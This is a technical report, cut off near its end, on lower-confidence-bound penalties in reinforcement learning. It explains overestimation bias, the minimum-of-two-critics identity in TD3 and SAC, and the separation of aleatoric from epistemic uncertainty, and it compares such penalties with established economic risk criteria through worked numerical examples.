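# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning by penalising the variance of value estimates: what lower confidence bounds do and where they fail

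## What does it mean to subtract the spread from a value estimate?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents do this by estimating how good each action is. The estimates contain errors, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions it has overestimated. A common remedy is to train several estimators and choose actions using the average of their estimates minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This quantity is a lower confidence bound (LCB). The penalty is larger for actions whose estimates differ more, so the agent tends to avoid them. Researchers use the penalty to keep training stable and to learn from fixed datasets, and some describe it as a way of avoiding risk.

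### Value estimates and how an agent learns them

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, for example the joint angles of a robot, and takes an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. The agent aims for a high total reward over time, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent prefers the shorter route.

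A value estimate, or Q-value, is the agent's prediction of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. A critic is the learned function, usually a neural network, that outputs these estimates. The name comes from actor-critic methods, in which a separate network, the actor, represents the policy and is trained to favour actions with high value estimates.

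To train a critic, one could wait until the end of an episode and compare its prediction with the rewards that actually arrived. Most methods discussed here take a single step instead and build a target from it:

target = reward + γ × (value estimate for the next state and action)

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the critic values the next state and action at 12. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, and training moves the current estimate part of the way towards it. This target is called bootstrapped because most of it comes from the critic's own output (in practice, often from a slightly older copy of the critic). Bootstrapping lets the critic learn from every step, but an error in the value of one state also spreads to the values of the states before it.

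### Why the best-looking action looks too good

Q-learning computes its target using the next action with the highest estimated value. Suppose that a state offers 100 actions, all truly worth 0.5, and that the critic values each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the 100 is too high on average. Cook (2026) calculates in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* that the largest and smallest of 100 standard normal draws are 5.015 apart on average. By symmetry, the largest is on average half that distance, or about 2.51 standard deviations, above the mean. The highest estimate therefore averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.75, which is three and a half times the true value. With ten actions, it would average about 1.27.

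In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler described the same effect in decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by estimated value and take the top one. The effect does not require normally distributed errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that if all m actions in a state have the same true value, their estimation errors sum to zero, and the mean squared error across actions is C > 0, then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

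With 100 actions and C = 0.25, that guaranteed excess is 0.05. The excess is this small only under an unusual pattern of errors, in which 99 actions are each overestimated by 0.05 and one is underestimated by almost 5. Independent normal errors produce an average excess of 1.25, about 25 times as much. The theorem therefore shows that the bias is upward but gives little indication of its usual size. For a simple problem with normally distributed rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound on the overestimation that grows with the variance of the rewards and the number of actions.

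Overestimation can mislead the agent because the bias differs between states. If every action looked too good by the same amount, the agent would still choose correctly. Murphy reproduces a standard example in which moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0, while moving left leads to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a variance of 1, so left is the worse choice. But the highest of the noisy estimates in that second state is often positive. Bootstrapping carries this error back to the start, and a Q-learning agent may go left.

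Actor-critic methods contain no explicit maximum over actions, since the policy changes by small gradient steps. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved under some basic assumptions that overestimation arises there too. In tests on two simulated robots, one walking and one hopping, they found that the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the discounted reward the policy collected over 1,000 episodes. They also warned of a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action and the next policy update reinforces it.

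An older remedy, Double Q-learning, uses one critic to select the action and another to evaluate it. If the two critics' errors are independent, the evaluation is right on average. In the example with 100 actions, the second critic would value the chosen action at 0.5. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this reduced the overestimation in actor-critic training but did not remove it. Their two critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's targets, so their errors were not independent. They therefore chose to err on the low side. They argued that underestimating an action does less harm because the policy avoids that action, so the error does not spread in the same way.

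### The mean, the spread and the bound

An ensemble is a set of critics trained for the same task which differ in their starting weights, their training data or both. For a given state and action, let m be the mean of their k estimates. The spread σ is the standard deviation of those estimates, that is, the square root of the average squared distance from m. The rule is then

LCB = m − β × σ

where the multiplier β is the number of standard deviations to subtract. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) states it in this form for any number of critics. At β = 0 the agent uses the plain average. Adding the term instead of subtracting it gives an upper confidence bound (UCB), which favours actions the critics disagree about.

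In this example, five critics each estimate the value of two actions. Their estimates are 10, 10, 11, 9 and 10 for action A, and 16, 6, 14, 8 and 16 for action B. The means are 10 and 12. The squared distances from the mean add up to 2 for A and 88 for B. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives spreads of 0.63 and 4.20.

| β | LCB of A | LCB of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | B |
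| 0.5 | 9.7 | 9.9 | B |
| 1 | 9.4 | 7.8 | A |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.6 | A |

The agent stops choosing B once β exceeds (12 − 10)/(4.20 − 0.63), or about 0.56, because B's extra penalty is then larger than its lead in the mean. Only β changes between the rows, so the ensemble's mean estimate is still higher for B. β sets how much average value the agent gives up to avoid disagreement within the ensemble.

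Some software divides by k − 1 instead of k when computing a standard deviation. The spreads then become 0.71 and 4.69, and the flip moves to β = 0.50. The difference is small with five critics but a factor of 1.41 with two, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

The formula uses only the critics' estimates. Researchers usually interpret disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's lack of data, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. Despite its name, a lower confidence bound also has no guaranteed confidence level. If the true value were normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, it would lie above the β = 1 bound about 84% of the time, but ensemble training does not ensure this.

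### Choosing actions, training the policy and building targets

A designer can apply the bound when the agent chooses its actions. The agent computes the LCB of every available action and takes the highest, while the critics go on learning from ordinary targets. Setting β back to zero restores the old choices at once, because the penalty has left no direct trace in the critics. (It still affects which experience the agent gathers.)

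When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the agent cannot list every action and compare their LCBs. The designer can instead train the policy network to output actions with a high LCB. The penalty then affects the policy's weights, so it still influences the agent's actions after training, even if the agent no longer uses the critics.

The bound can also replace the value estimate inside the critics' targets. In the earlier example with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, if the next action is B, the target is 11.8 with the ensemble mean and 1 + 0.9 × 7.8, or about 8.0, with the LCB at β = 1. The critics then learn the lower number as the value of the earlier state and action, even if they agreed about that state, and these deductions can add up over many steps.

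These choices are independent, so an algorithm can combine them, even with opposite signs. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) used a lower bound for the policy and the targets but an upper bound for choosing actions during training. A statement that an agent "uses a lower confidence bound" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where the agent uses it.

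### The smaller of two critics

Two of the best-known algorithms for continuous control, Fujimoto and colleagues' TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient) and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), apply the penalty even though their standard formulas contain no β or standard deviation. Both train two critics and use the smaller of their two estimates. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes SAC as alternating between training the value function and training the policy. SAC also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness.

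The minimum of two critics' estimates is exactly their mean minus one standard deviation. The two estimates are equally far from their mean, so the standard deviation is half the gap between them, and subtracting it from the mean gives the smaller estimate. If the critics output 8 and 14, the mean is 11, the standard deviation is 3, and 11 − 3 = 8. Ciosek and colleagues derive this identity for TD3 and SAC, but they write the bound with a plus sign, so their multiplier is −1 where the convention here gives β = 1. The identity holds however the errors are distributed, provided the standard deviation formula divides by k, the number of critics, rather than k − 1.

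TD3 uses the minimum of the two critics' estimates only in the critics' targets, and trains the policy on the first critic alone. SAC also uses the minimum in the policy's training objective, as the loss functions in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) show. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced the minimum to reduce overestimation, and noted as a secondary benefit that it favours states whose value estimates have low variance.

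With more than two critics, the identity becomes an approximation. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) extends SAC to N critics and takes the minimum over all of them. If the N estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected minimum lies a fixed number of standard deviations below the mean. That number plays the role of β and depends only on N. For ten critics it is about 1.54, half of Cook's expected range of 3.078. The approximation that An and colleagues use gives 1.56.

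Taking the minimum over more critics is a computationally inefficient way to raise β. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) points out that the method of An and colleagues needed up to 500 critics on some datasets. By the same approximation, the expected minimum of 500 critics is about 3.0 standard deviations below the mean, which is roughly twice the penalty from 10 critics. An explicit multiplier could provide the same increase without adding critics.

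The β of 1 for two critics is measured in standard deviations of the two estimates themselves, while the 1.54 for ten is measured in standard deviations of the distribution the estimates come from. Two draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.128 of its standard deviations on average, so the smaller one is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean. In these units, going from two critics to ten raises the penalty from 0.56 to 1.54, almost threefold. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a related warning that even at a fixed β, the expected size of the penalty changes with the number of critics if one computes the variance by dividing by k. At β = 1, the penalty averages 0.56 of the underlying standard deviation with two critics and about 0.92 with ten.

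### Standard deviation or variance

Papers often describe this as a penalty on variance. An and colleagues, for instance, describe penalising actions with high-variance estimates, but their formula subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Subtracting the variance itself, m − λ × σ², is a different rule, because variance is in squared units of reward.

The effect of a variance penalty depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten, as in a switch from centimetres to millimetres, leaves the task and the best policy unchanged. The value estimates and their standard deviation grow tenfold, but their variance grows a hundredfold. In the example with five critics, the variances are 0.4 for A and 17.6 for B. With λ = 0.1, A scores 9.96 and B scores 10.24, so B is chosen. After the change of units, the means are 100 and 120 and the variances are 40 and 1,760. The same λ now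 gives 96 for A and −56 for B, so A is chosen. Dividing λ by ten would restore the original choice.

The standard-deviation rule does not have this problem, because both sides of the comparison grow tenfold and the flip stays at β = 0.56. Even with the units fixed, doubling the spread doubles a penalty on the standard deviation but quadruples a penalty on the variance. A variance penalty therefore lowers the value estimate very little for actions on which the critics nearly agree, and very heavily for those on which they are far apart.

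## Does the spread measure chance in the world or the agent's ignorance?

The return, meaning the total discounted reward that follows an action, can be uncertain because the environment is random or because the agent has seen too little of it. Enough data removes the agent's ignorance but not the randomness, so an agent that knows the odds of a gamble will keep avoiding it only if it is averse to chance itself. In theory, the spread of an ordinary ensemble reflects only ignorance, but this holds only loosely for neural networks. Some algorithms deliberately penalise both kinds of uncertainty.

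### How the two kinds of uncertainty add up

More data reduce epistemic uncertainty (the agent's ignorance) but do not remove aleatoric uncertainty (chance in the environment). The boundary between them depends on what the agent can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as chance but could predict better if they knew the coin's full physical state. Similarly, a robot without a wind sensor has to treat gusts as chance, but it could learn to anticipate them if it had one.

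Let G be the return after a given action in a given state. The agent does not know which model of the environment is correct, so it considers several plausible models, each with some probability. Model θ predicts a mean return μ(θ) and a variance v(θ). If one picks a model at random and then draws a return from it, the variance of that return is

Var(G) = E[G²] − (E[G])²

Within model θ, the average of G² is v(θ) + μ(θ)². Averaging over the models therefore gives

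Var(G) = E[v(θ)] + (E[μ(θ)²] − (E[μ(θ)])²)

The part in brackets is the variance of μ(θ), so

variance of return = average variance within each model + variance of the mean across models

By the law of total variance, the variance of the predicted return is the average variance within the models plus the variance of their means. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe this as the usual way to split uncertainty when a network predicts a number. The within-model variance is the aleatoric estimate and the variance of the means is the epistemic one. Suppose two equally plausible models predict mean returns of 8 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 3. The within-model variance is 9, the variance of the means is 4 and the total is 13. Data that rule out one model reduce the total to 9, and more data cannot reduce it further.

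An ordinary critic outputs only an estimate of the mean return. Training moves this estimate towards the average of the critic's targets, and the critic has no output for how widely the targets vary. In principle, such critics can therefore differ only in their estimates of the mean, so the σ in the lower confidence bound is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty alone. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets the many-critic version of SAC this way, treating each critic's output as one plausible set of action values. *DISCOVER* (2025), which uses an ensemble of six critics, gives the intuition that critics converge to the same value on experience they have trained on often and differ more on experience they have rarely seen.

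### A gamble the agent knows well

An agent chooses between two slot machines, or arms. The coin arm pays 0 or 20 on the flip of a fair coin, so its payoff has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. The steady arm pays 9.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. After n pulls of an arm, the standard error of the agent's estimate of its mean is the payoff's standard deviation divided by √n. After 100 pulls of each arm, the standard error is 1.0 for the coin arm and 0.1 for the steady arm, but a single payoff from the coin arm still has a standard deviation of 10.

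The table assumes that the ensemble's spread equals the standard error, that the estimated means are correct and that β = 1.

| Pulls of each arm | Spread, coin arm | Spread, steady arm | LCB, coin arm | LCB, steady arm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 9.30 | Steady |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 9.40 | Steady |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 9.45 | Coin |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 9.49 | Coin |

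The agent switches to the coin arm at 324 pulls. Noise keeps that arm's penalty high for longer, since it needs 100 times as many pulls as the steady arm to reach the same spread. But the penalty eventually shrinks towards zero, and the agent ignores the risk of a gamble it knows well. An agent that subtracted the standard deviation of the payoffs themselves would score the coin arm at 0 and the steady arm at 8.5 in every row, and would never choose the coin.

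The spread equals the standard error only if the critics differ from one another as much as estimates from separate sets of 100 pulls would. If five critics all average the same 100 pulls, the spread is zero, even though their shared estimate is typically off by about 1.0. A large ensemble in which each critic learns from its own random resample of those pulls would have a spread close to 1.0.

A fixed learning rate causes the opposite problem. Suppose each critic moves its estimate 1% of the way towards every new payoff and sees its own independent payoffs. However long training lasts, the estimates keep fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 for the coin arm and 0.07 for the steady arm. At β = 1 the bounds are about 9.29 and 9.43, so this agent keeps preferring the steady arm. Chance in the environment therefore produces a lasting penalty, even though the critics output only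 means.

*Ensemble-MIX* (2025), which trains several agents together, notes that disagreement within its ensemble reflects the randomness of the other agents' policies as well as unfamiliarity with those policies. It also cites earlier work that added noise to an environment and used the variability of an ensemble to find the noisy states.

### Measuring chance and ignorance separately

Estimating both parts requires each critic to predict a distribution of returns instead of a single mean. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022), each member of an ensemble outputs a mean and a noise level. Following the law of total variance, the average noise level estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

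*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) describes the return by its quantiles, the values below which given fractions of the outcomes fall. It compares the networks one quantile at a time, which divides the total variance slightly differently. Suppose that network 1 predicts returns of 0 and 20 with equal probability, while network 2 predicts 8 and 12. Both means are 10, so an ordinary ensemble would show no spread. Applying the law of total variance network by network makes the whole variance of 52 aleatoric. In the quantile method, the two low values (0 and 8) have a variance of 16, and so do the two high values (20 and 12), so the epistemic part is 16. Averaging the networks at each quantile gives 4 and 16, whose variance of 36 is the aleatoric part. The total is still 52, but this method counts the networks' disagreement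 about the action's risk as ignorance.

Two networks are enough for unbiased estimates. Half the average squared difference between their quantiles estimates the epistemic part, and the covariance between their quantiles estimates the aleatoric part. An error that only one network makes raises the variance of that network's own quantiles but, on average, not the covariance, so the variance within a single network tends to overestimate chance in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) applies the same split with an explicit ensemble instead of two networks.

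Clements and colleagues used the aleatoric estimate to discourage risk and the epistemic estimate to encourage exploration. Their agent subtracts a multiple λ of the aleatoric standard deviation from each action's mean. It then draws a random score around the result, with a variance proportional to the epistemic estimate, and takes the action with the highest score. Unfamiliar actions sometimes receive a high draw, so the agent tries them, whereas a lower confidence bound penalises actions on which the estimates disagree.

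One experiment used a small grid with a cliff. Each step cost 1 point, reaching the goal earned 10, and whenever the agent stood on the ledge, wind had a 5% chance of blowing it off. The path along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8, while the safe path always returned 4. With λ = 0.5, the penalty outweighs the ledge's 0.8-point advantage if the standard deviation of its return exceeds 1.6. The risk-averse agents learned the safe path, and the risk-neutral ones kept to the ledge. Agents that estimated chance from a single network took longer to discover the safe path and fell more often during training. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty alone would have shrunk as the agent learned, and the agent would then have moved to the ledge for its higher average return.

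Experiments by Charpentier and colleagues raise doubts about whether the ensemble's epistemic estimate shrinks in practice. They added four kinds of uncertainty estimate to deep Q-networks and trained them on three simple control tasks. Only the estimate from Posterior Networks, which measure how densely the training data cover a state, fell during training. The estimates from the ensemble and from dropout (which switches off random parts of a single network) rose or failed to settle. One possible reason is that value estimates grow as an agent improves, so the gaps between critics can widen in absolute terms. The ensemble also did poorly at recognising states that were pure noise.

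The two estimates still carried different information. Agents that chose actions by sampling from the epistemic distribution learned faster than agents that sampled from the aleatoric one, and they performed better when the researchers perturbed the environment.

### Penalising both at once

Some methods don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty and subtract a multiple of the pooled standard deviation. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2019) introduced one, RAVE (Risk Averse Value Expansion), in *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion*. RAVE trains an ensemble of models of the environment, each of which outputs a probability distribution over next states and rewards. The agent samples many short simulated futures from these models, adds a critic's value estimate at the end of each, and uses the mean minus α standard deviations as the training target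 (α corresponds to β in this report). The samples vary because the models predict different distributions and because each prediction is drawn at random, so the penalty covers both kinds of uncertainty.

After 100 pulls of the coin arm, the aleatoric variance is 100 and the epistemic variance is 1, so the pooled standard deviation is √101, or about 10.05. After 10,000 pulls, it is 10.00. The pooled penalty therefore hardly changes as the agent learns, and where chance is large, it contains almost no information about the agent's ignorance.

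On a simulated hopping robot, Zhou and colleagues found that probabilistic models outperformed an earlier method with deterministic models even at α = 0. Adding the penalty improved the results further. A constant α of 2 stabilised performance quickly but kept it low, which they attribute to a lack of exploration, while α = 0.5 led to larger fluctuations. They therefore made the multiplier depend on how well the models predict the next state:

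α(s, a) = max{0, α × (1 − squared prediction error / Z)}

where Z is a scaling constant. The multiplier is near zero where the models predict badly and rises to α where they predict well. This removes most of the penalty in unfamiliar situations and leaves it in familiar ones, where the remaining uncertainty is mostly chance. In a competition to control a simulated human body, which RAVE won, the agent fell in 1.3% of episodes, compared with 15% for an agent that used an ensemble of ordinary critics. The two agents differed in more than the penalty, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from it.

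In *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023) object to methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty (the agent's ignorance) and aleatoric uncertainty (chance in the world) separately, then take a weighted sum. They argue that the sum understates the effect of ignorance, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks during training and aleatoric uncertainty does not. Their agent instead learns one return distribution with uncertain parameters, and chooses actions by that distribution's mean minus its variance. It collected more reward than three alternatives on two Atari games and a driving simulator. An agent guided only by epistemic uncertainty did especially badly at driving. But because the rule subtracts a variance, the agent's choices depend on the units of reward.

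### One Risk to Rule Them All

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, tested what each kind of uncertainty contributes to a pooled penalty. Their algorithm, 1R2R, learns from a fixed dataset. It first trains an ensemble of models that each predict a normal distribution over the next state and reward. It then generates short imagined sequences that start from states in the dataset. At each step it draws several candidate next states from the ensemble, estimates their values and makes the low-value candidates more likely. SAC then learns from a mixture of this distorted experience and the real data.

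1R2R does not subtract a standard deviation. One version uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases, and another uses the Wang measure, which reweights the whole distribution of outcomes. But under normal distributions, the CVaR version reduces to the same kind of formula. Suppose that each model's prediction of the next state has a standard deviation σ_A, that the models' means vary with a standard deviation σ_E, and that value changes linearly with the next state, with slope K. Rigter and colleagues prove that the value of the next state is then normally distributed with variance

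K² × (σ_A² + σ_E²)

This is the law of total variance again, with σ_A for chance and σ_E for ignorance. They also give the corresponding formula for CVaR, which for the worst 10% of cases is the mean minus 1.755 times the pooled standard deviation. With K = 1, σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4, the pooled standard deviation is 5 and the penalty is 8.8. If more data reduced σ_E to zero, the penalty would fall to 5.3 and stay there.

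Experiments on two tasks with random outcomes removed either the risk aversion or the ensemble. In the currency task, the agent must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. In the HIV task, it chooses doses of two drugs whose effectiveness varies. The table shows the CVaR version's scores, where higher is better.

| Version | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
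|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| Without the ensemble | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |

On currency exchange, removing risk aversion halved the score in the worst 10% of runs and raised the average by about a quarter. Removing the ensemble changed little. A single model already predicts how much the exchange rate varies, so nearly all of the benefit of risk aversion came from accounting for aleatoric uncertainty. The HIV results point to some benefit from both risk aversion and the ensemble, but the reduced versions' scores varied so much across the five training runs that the differences are uncertain.

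The researchers repeated these removals on a standard set of twelve datasets from three simulated robots, whose tasks had no randomness, so the only real uncertainty was epistemic. Without the ensemble, at least one training run diverged on each of two datasets, both collected by robots that moved at random. Training also diverged on these two when the researchers kept the ensemble but removed the risk aversion, so the agent needed both there. Training without the ensemble did not diverge on the other ten. The noise that a single model predicts can also rise where data are scarce, and this may have partly made up for the missing disagreement between models.

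Rigter and colleagues also compared 1R2R with CODAC, which handles risk and unfamiliar actions with different techniques. CODAC did slightly better than 1R2R in the worst 10% of currency runs (67.6) and much worse in the worst 10% of HIV runs (26.7). As future work, Rigter and colleagues suggest giving each source of uncertainty its own weight, especially if the agent estimates one of them poorly.

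### Which kind should an agent avoid?

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and proposes two categories of risk that match this split. A domain risk exists only if an action can have more than one outcome. An exploration risk is a bad outcome that the agent has not yet explored enough, and it can disappear as the agent learns. In a world without randomness, a hole in the ground is an exploration risk but not a domain risk, because an experienced agent can always walk around it.

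Whether an agent should avoid chance depends on what the user wants. In the currency task, risk aversion lowered the average by 20.9 points but raised results in the worst 10% of runs by 32.6 points. A firm that makes thousands of small exchanges would probably prefer the higher average, while someone converting their life savings might not. Aversion to ignorance is useful even to a user who cares only about the average, because an agent can lose reward by relying on poorly supported estimates. An agent with a fixed dataset cannot check such estimates by trying the action. If the agent is still exploring, a penalty on ignorance discourages it from making that check.

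Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, concludes from this that exploring agents should base their pessimism on aleatoric uncertainty only. His algorithm, STAC, trains a single critic that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the bootstrapped target one step ahead, and subtracts β times that standard deviation when training both the critic and the policy. On eight of nine control tasks, STAC scored higher than a variant that also predicts distributions but takes the minimum of two critics instead of subtracting a penalty.

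This is weaker evidence against epistemic penalties than it appears from the count. Özalp chose the best β and dropout settings for STAC on each task, and β had a large effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 lowered the score from 265.7 to −77.7 on a lunar-landing task but raised it from 1,132 to 3,364 on the hopping robot. The variant also seems to have been a poor example of its kind, since standard SAC, which also takes the minimum of two critics, scored 3,196 on the hopping robot against the variant's 944. DSAC, another algorithm with two critics, beat STAC on four of the nine tasks.

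Özalp also uses "aleatoric" more broadly than the definition above, to include variation in the targets that arises because the policy keeps changing during training. This variation occurs even in a deterministic environment, so some of what STAC penalises is a by-product of learning and would disappear if the policy stopped changing. The penalty did produce risk aversion in a random environment, a navigation task with a zone that occasionally deducted 10 points. Agents with a higher β took the long way around the zone, although Özalp trained only one agent for each value of β.

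### Can deep networks tell the two apart?

A designer who wants to penalise only one kind of uncertainty needs estimates that respond to that kind and ignore the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and found none that did this in practice. *Position* (Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, so the two ranked images in almost the same order. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at recognising unfamiliar images. A more recent position paper on joint distributions, *Position* (2026), cites several studies in which the aleatoric estimates were better. These results concern image classification, so they do not show how large the overlap is in critics. Critics pose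 a further difficulty because their targets change during training.

A network cannot easily distinguish its own errors from noise. Jiménez and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset in which one region had almost no noise but followed a complicated curve. An ensemble of networks smoothed over the curve and fitted the resulting errors as noise, so the aleatoric estimate was too high. The networks also made nearly the same errors as each other, so the epistemic estimate stayed low where the predictions were wrong.

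The same researchers measured how much disagreement an ensemble misses. They drew 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each, which shows how predictions vary with both the data and the random starting weights. A standard ensemble of ten networks trained on a single dataset captured only the variation from starting weights and similar random choices in training. Like the critics that all average the same 100 pulls, it missed the variation due to the data. Training each network on a resample of the data did not fully correct the underestimate.

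The size of the networks can also affect the spread. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes findings that epistemic estimates can vanish as networks grow, even when the amount of data stays the same. If this also happens in critics, switching to larger ones would shrink the penalty even if the agent had learned nothing new. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which trains an ensemble of critics to control a power grid, adds a training term that pushes their mean estimates apart to prevent such a collapse. The spread then depends partly on the strength of that term, so a β chosen for one strength may not suit another.

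Some recent papers report better separation of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *HybridFlow* (2025) found lower correlations between the two estimates than standard training produced on three datasets with numerical targets. But a low correlation doesn't prove that the separation worked, because the true uncertainties may be correlated, as when regions with little data are also noisy. *JUCAL* (2026) adjusts the two components of an ensemble's uncertainty separately to improve their calibration. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts that no method can estimate epistemic uncertainty correctly everywhere, but argues that calibrated estimates can be trustworthy locally.

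Even perfect estimates would not always fit the two categories. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not due to chance, yet no amount of data of the same kind reduces it, even though a single observation of a different kind removes it. This can happen when a fixed dataset never contains a certain action. More records from the same source would leave the action's value unknown, but trying it once might settle the question. For such an action, the penalty vanishes with more data only if the new data include the action.

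Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, and checking separately for systematic errors on data the networks have not seen. The penalty in a lower confidence bound is therefore more likely to be too small than too large when the critics have all learned from the same data.

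## Is subtracting the spread a sound form of risk aversion?

A risk-averse person may turn down a gamble with a high average payoff because it might go badly. Economists have several formulas for this preference, and the lower confidence bound resembles them because it gives up some of the mean for a smaller standard deviation. The resemblance is close when outcomes follow a normal distribution, but when they are lopsided, an agent using the bound can reject an option that is never worse than the alternative. The bound also penalises disagreement between critics rather than variation in outcomes. This amounts to treating the agent's ignorance as a kind of gamble, which not everyone accepts as rational.

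### The established criteria

Let G be an uncertain payoff with mean m and standard deviation σ. The mean–variance criterion scores G as m − λσ², where λ sets the aversion to risk. The criterion goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios.

Exponential utility, also called entropic risk, first passes each payoff through a curve that flattens as payoffs rise, so that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. It then averages the results and converts the average back into units of payoff:

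score = −(1/η) × log E[exp(−ηG)]

A larger η means more aversion to risk. For small η, exp(−ηG) is approximately 1 − ηG + η²G²/2, and its average is 1 − ηE[G] + η²E[G²]/2. Since log(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2, the logarithm is approximately −ηE[G] + (η²/2)(E[G²] − E[G]²). The last bracket is the variance, so dividing by −η gives

score ≈ m − (η/2) × σ²

Exponential utility is therefore roughly the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and exactly that when payoffs are normally distributed. *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) uses the same expansion to relate the two criteria.

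1R2R used a third criterion, CVaR, which is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of cases. For normally distributed payoffs, CVaR at α = 10% equals a lower confidence bound with β = 1.755.

For normal payoffs, all of these criteria depend only on the mean and the spread, but they penalise the spread by different amounts. A payoff with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 10 with β = 1, 11.6 with either λ = 0.1 or η = 0.2, and 8.5 under CVaR at 10%.

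### A better option with a lower score

Option A pays 10 for certain. Option B pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 110 with probability 0.1. B never pays less than A and sometimes pays far more. Its mean is 20, its variance is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900, and its standard deviation is 30.

| Criterion | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 20 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 10 | −10 |
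| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 10 | −70 |
| Exponential utility, η = 0.2 | 10 | 10.5 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest possible payoff | 10 | 10 |

Subtracting one standard deviation gives B a score of −10, which is 20 points below its worst payoff. Subtracting β standard deviations ranks A above B for any β above 1/3. CVaR and the minimum rate the options equally because neither counts the chance of 110, while exponential utility ranks B slightly higher. The approximation to exponential utility, m − (η/2)σ², gives −70 here because η is too large for the approximation to be accurate. At η = 0.002, the exact score and the approximation are both about 19.1.

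This happens because good surprises increase the standard deviation, as bad ones do. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) cites a result by Peter Fishburn that an option which dominates another in this way must have the higher mean. Its standard deviation can also be higher, so a large enough penalty can reverse the ranking. This cannot happen with two normal payoffs, because one dominates the other only if their standard deviations are equal.

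Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, set out the four properties that define a coherent risk measure. They write in terms of losses. Restated for rewards, the properties are:

- An option that never pays less than another never scores lower (monotonicity).
- Adding a certain amount to every payoff raises the score by that amount.
- Multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
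- Two payoffs held together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores.

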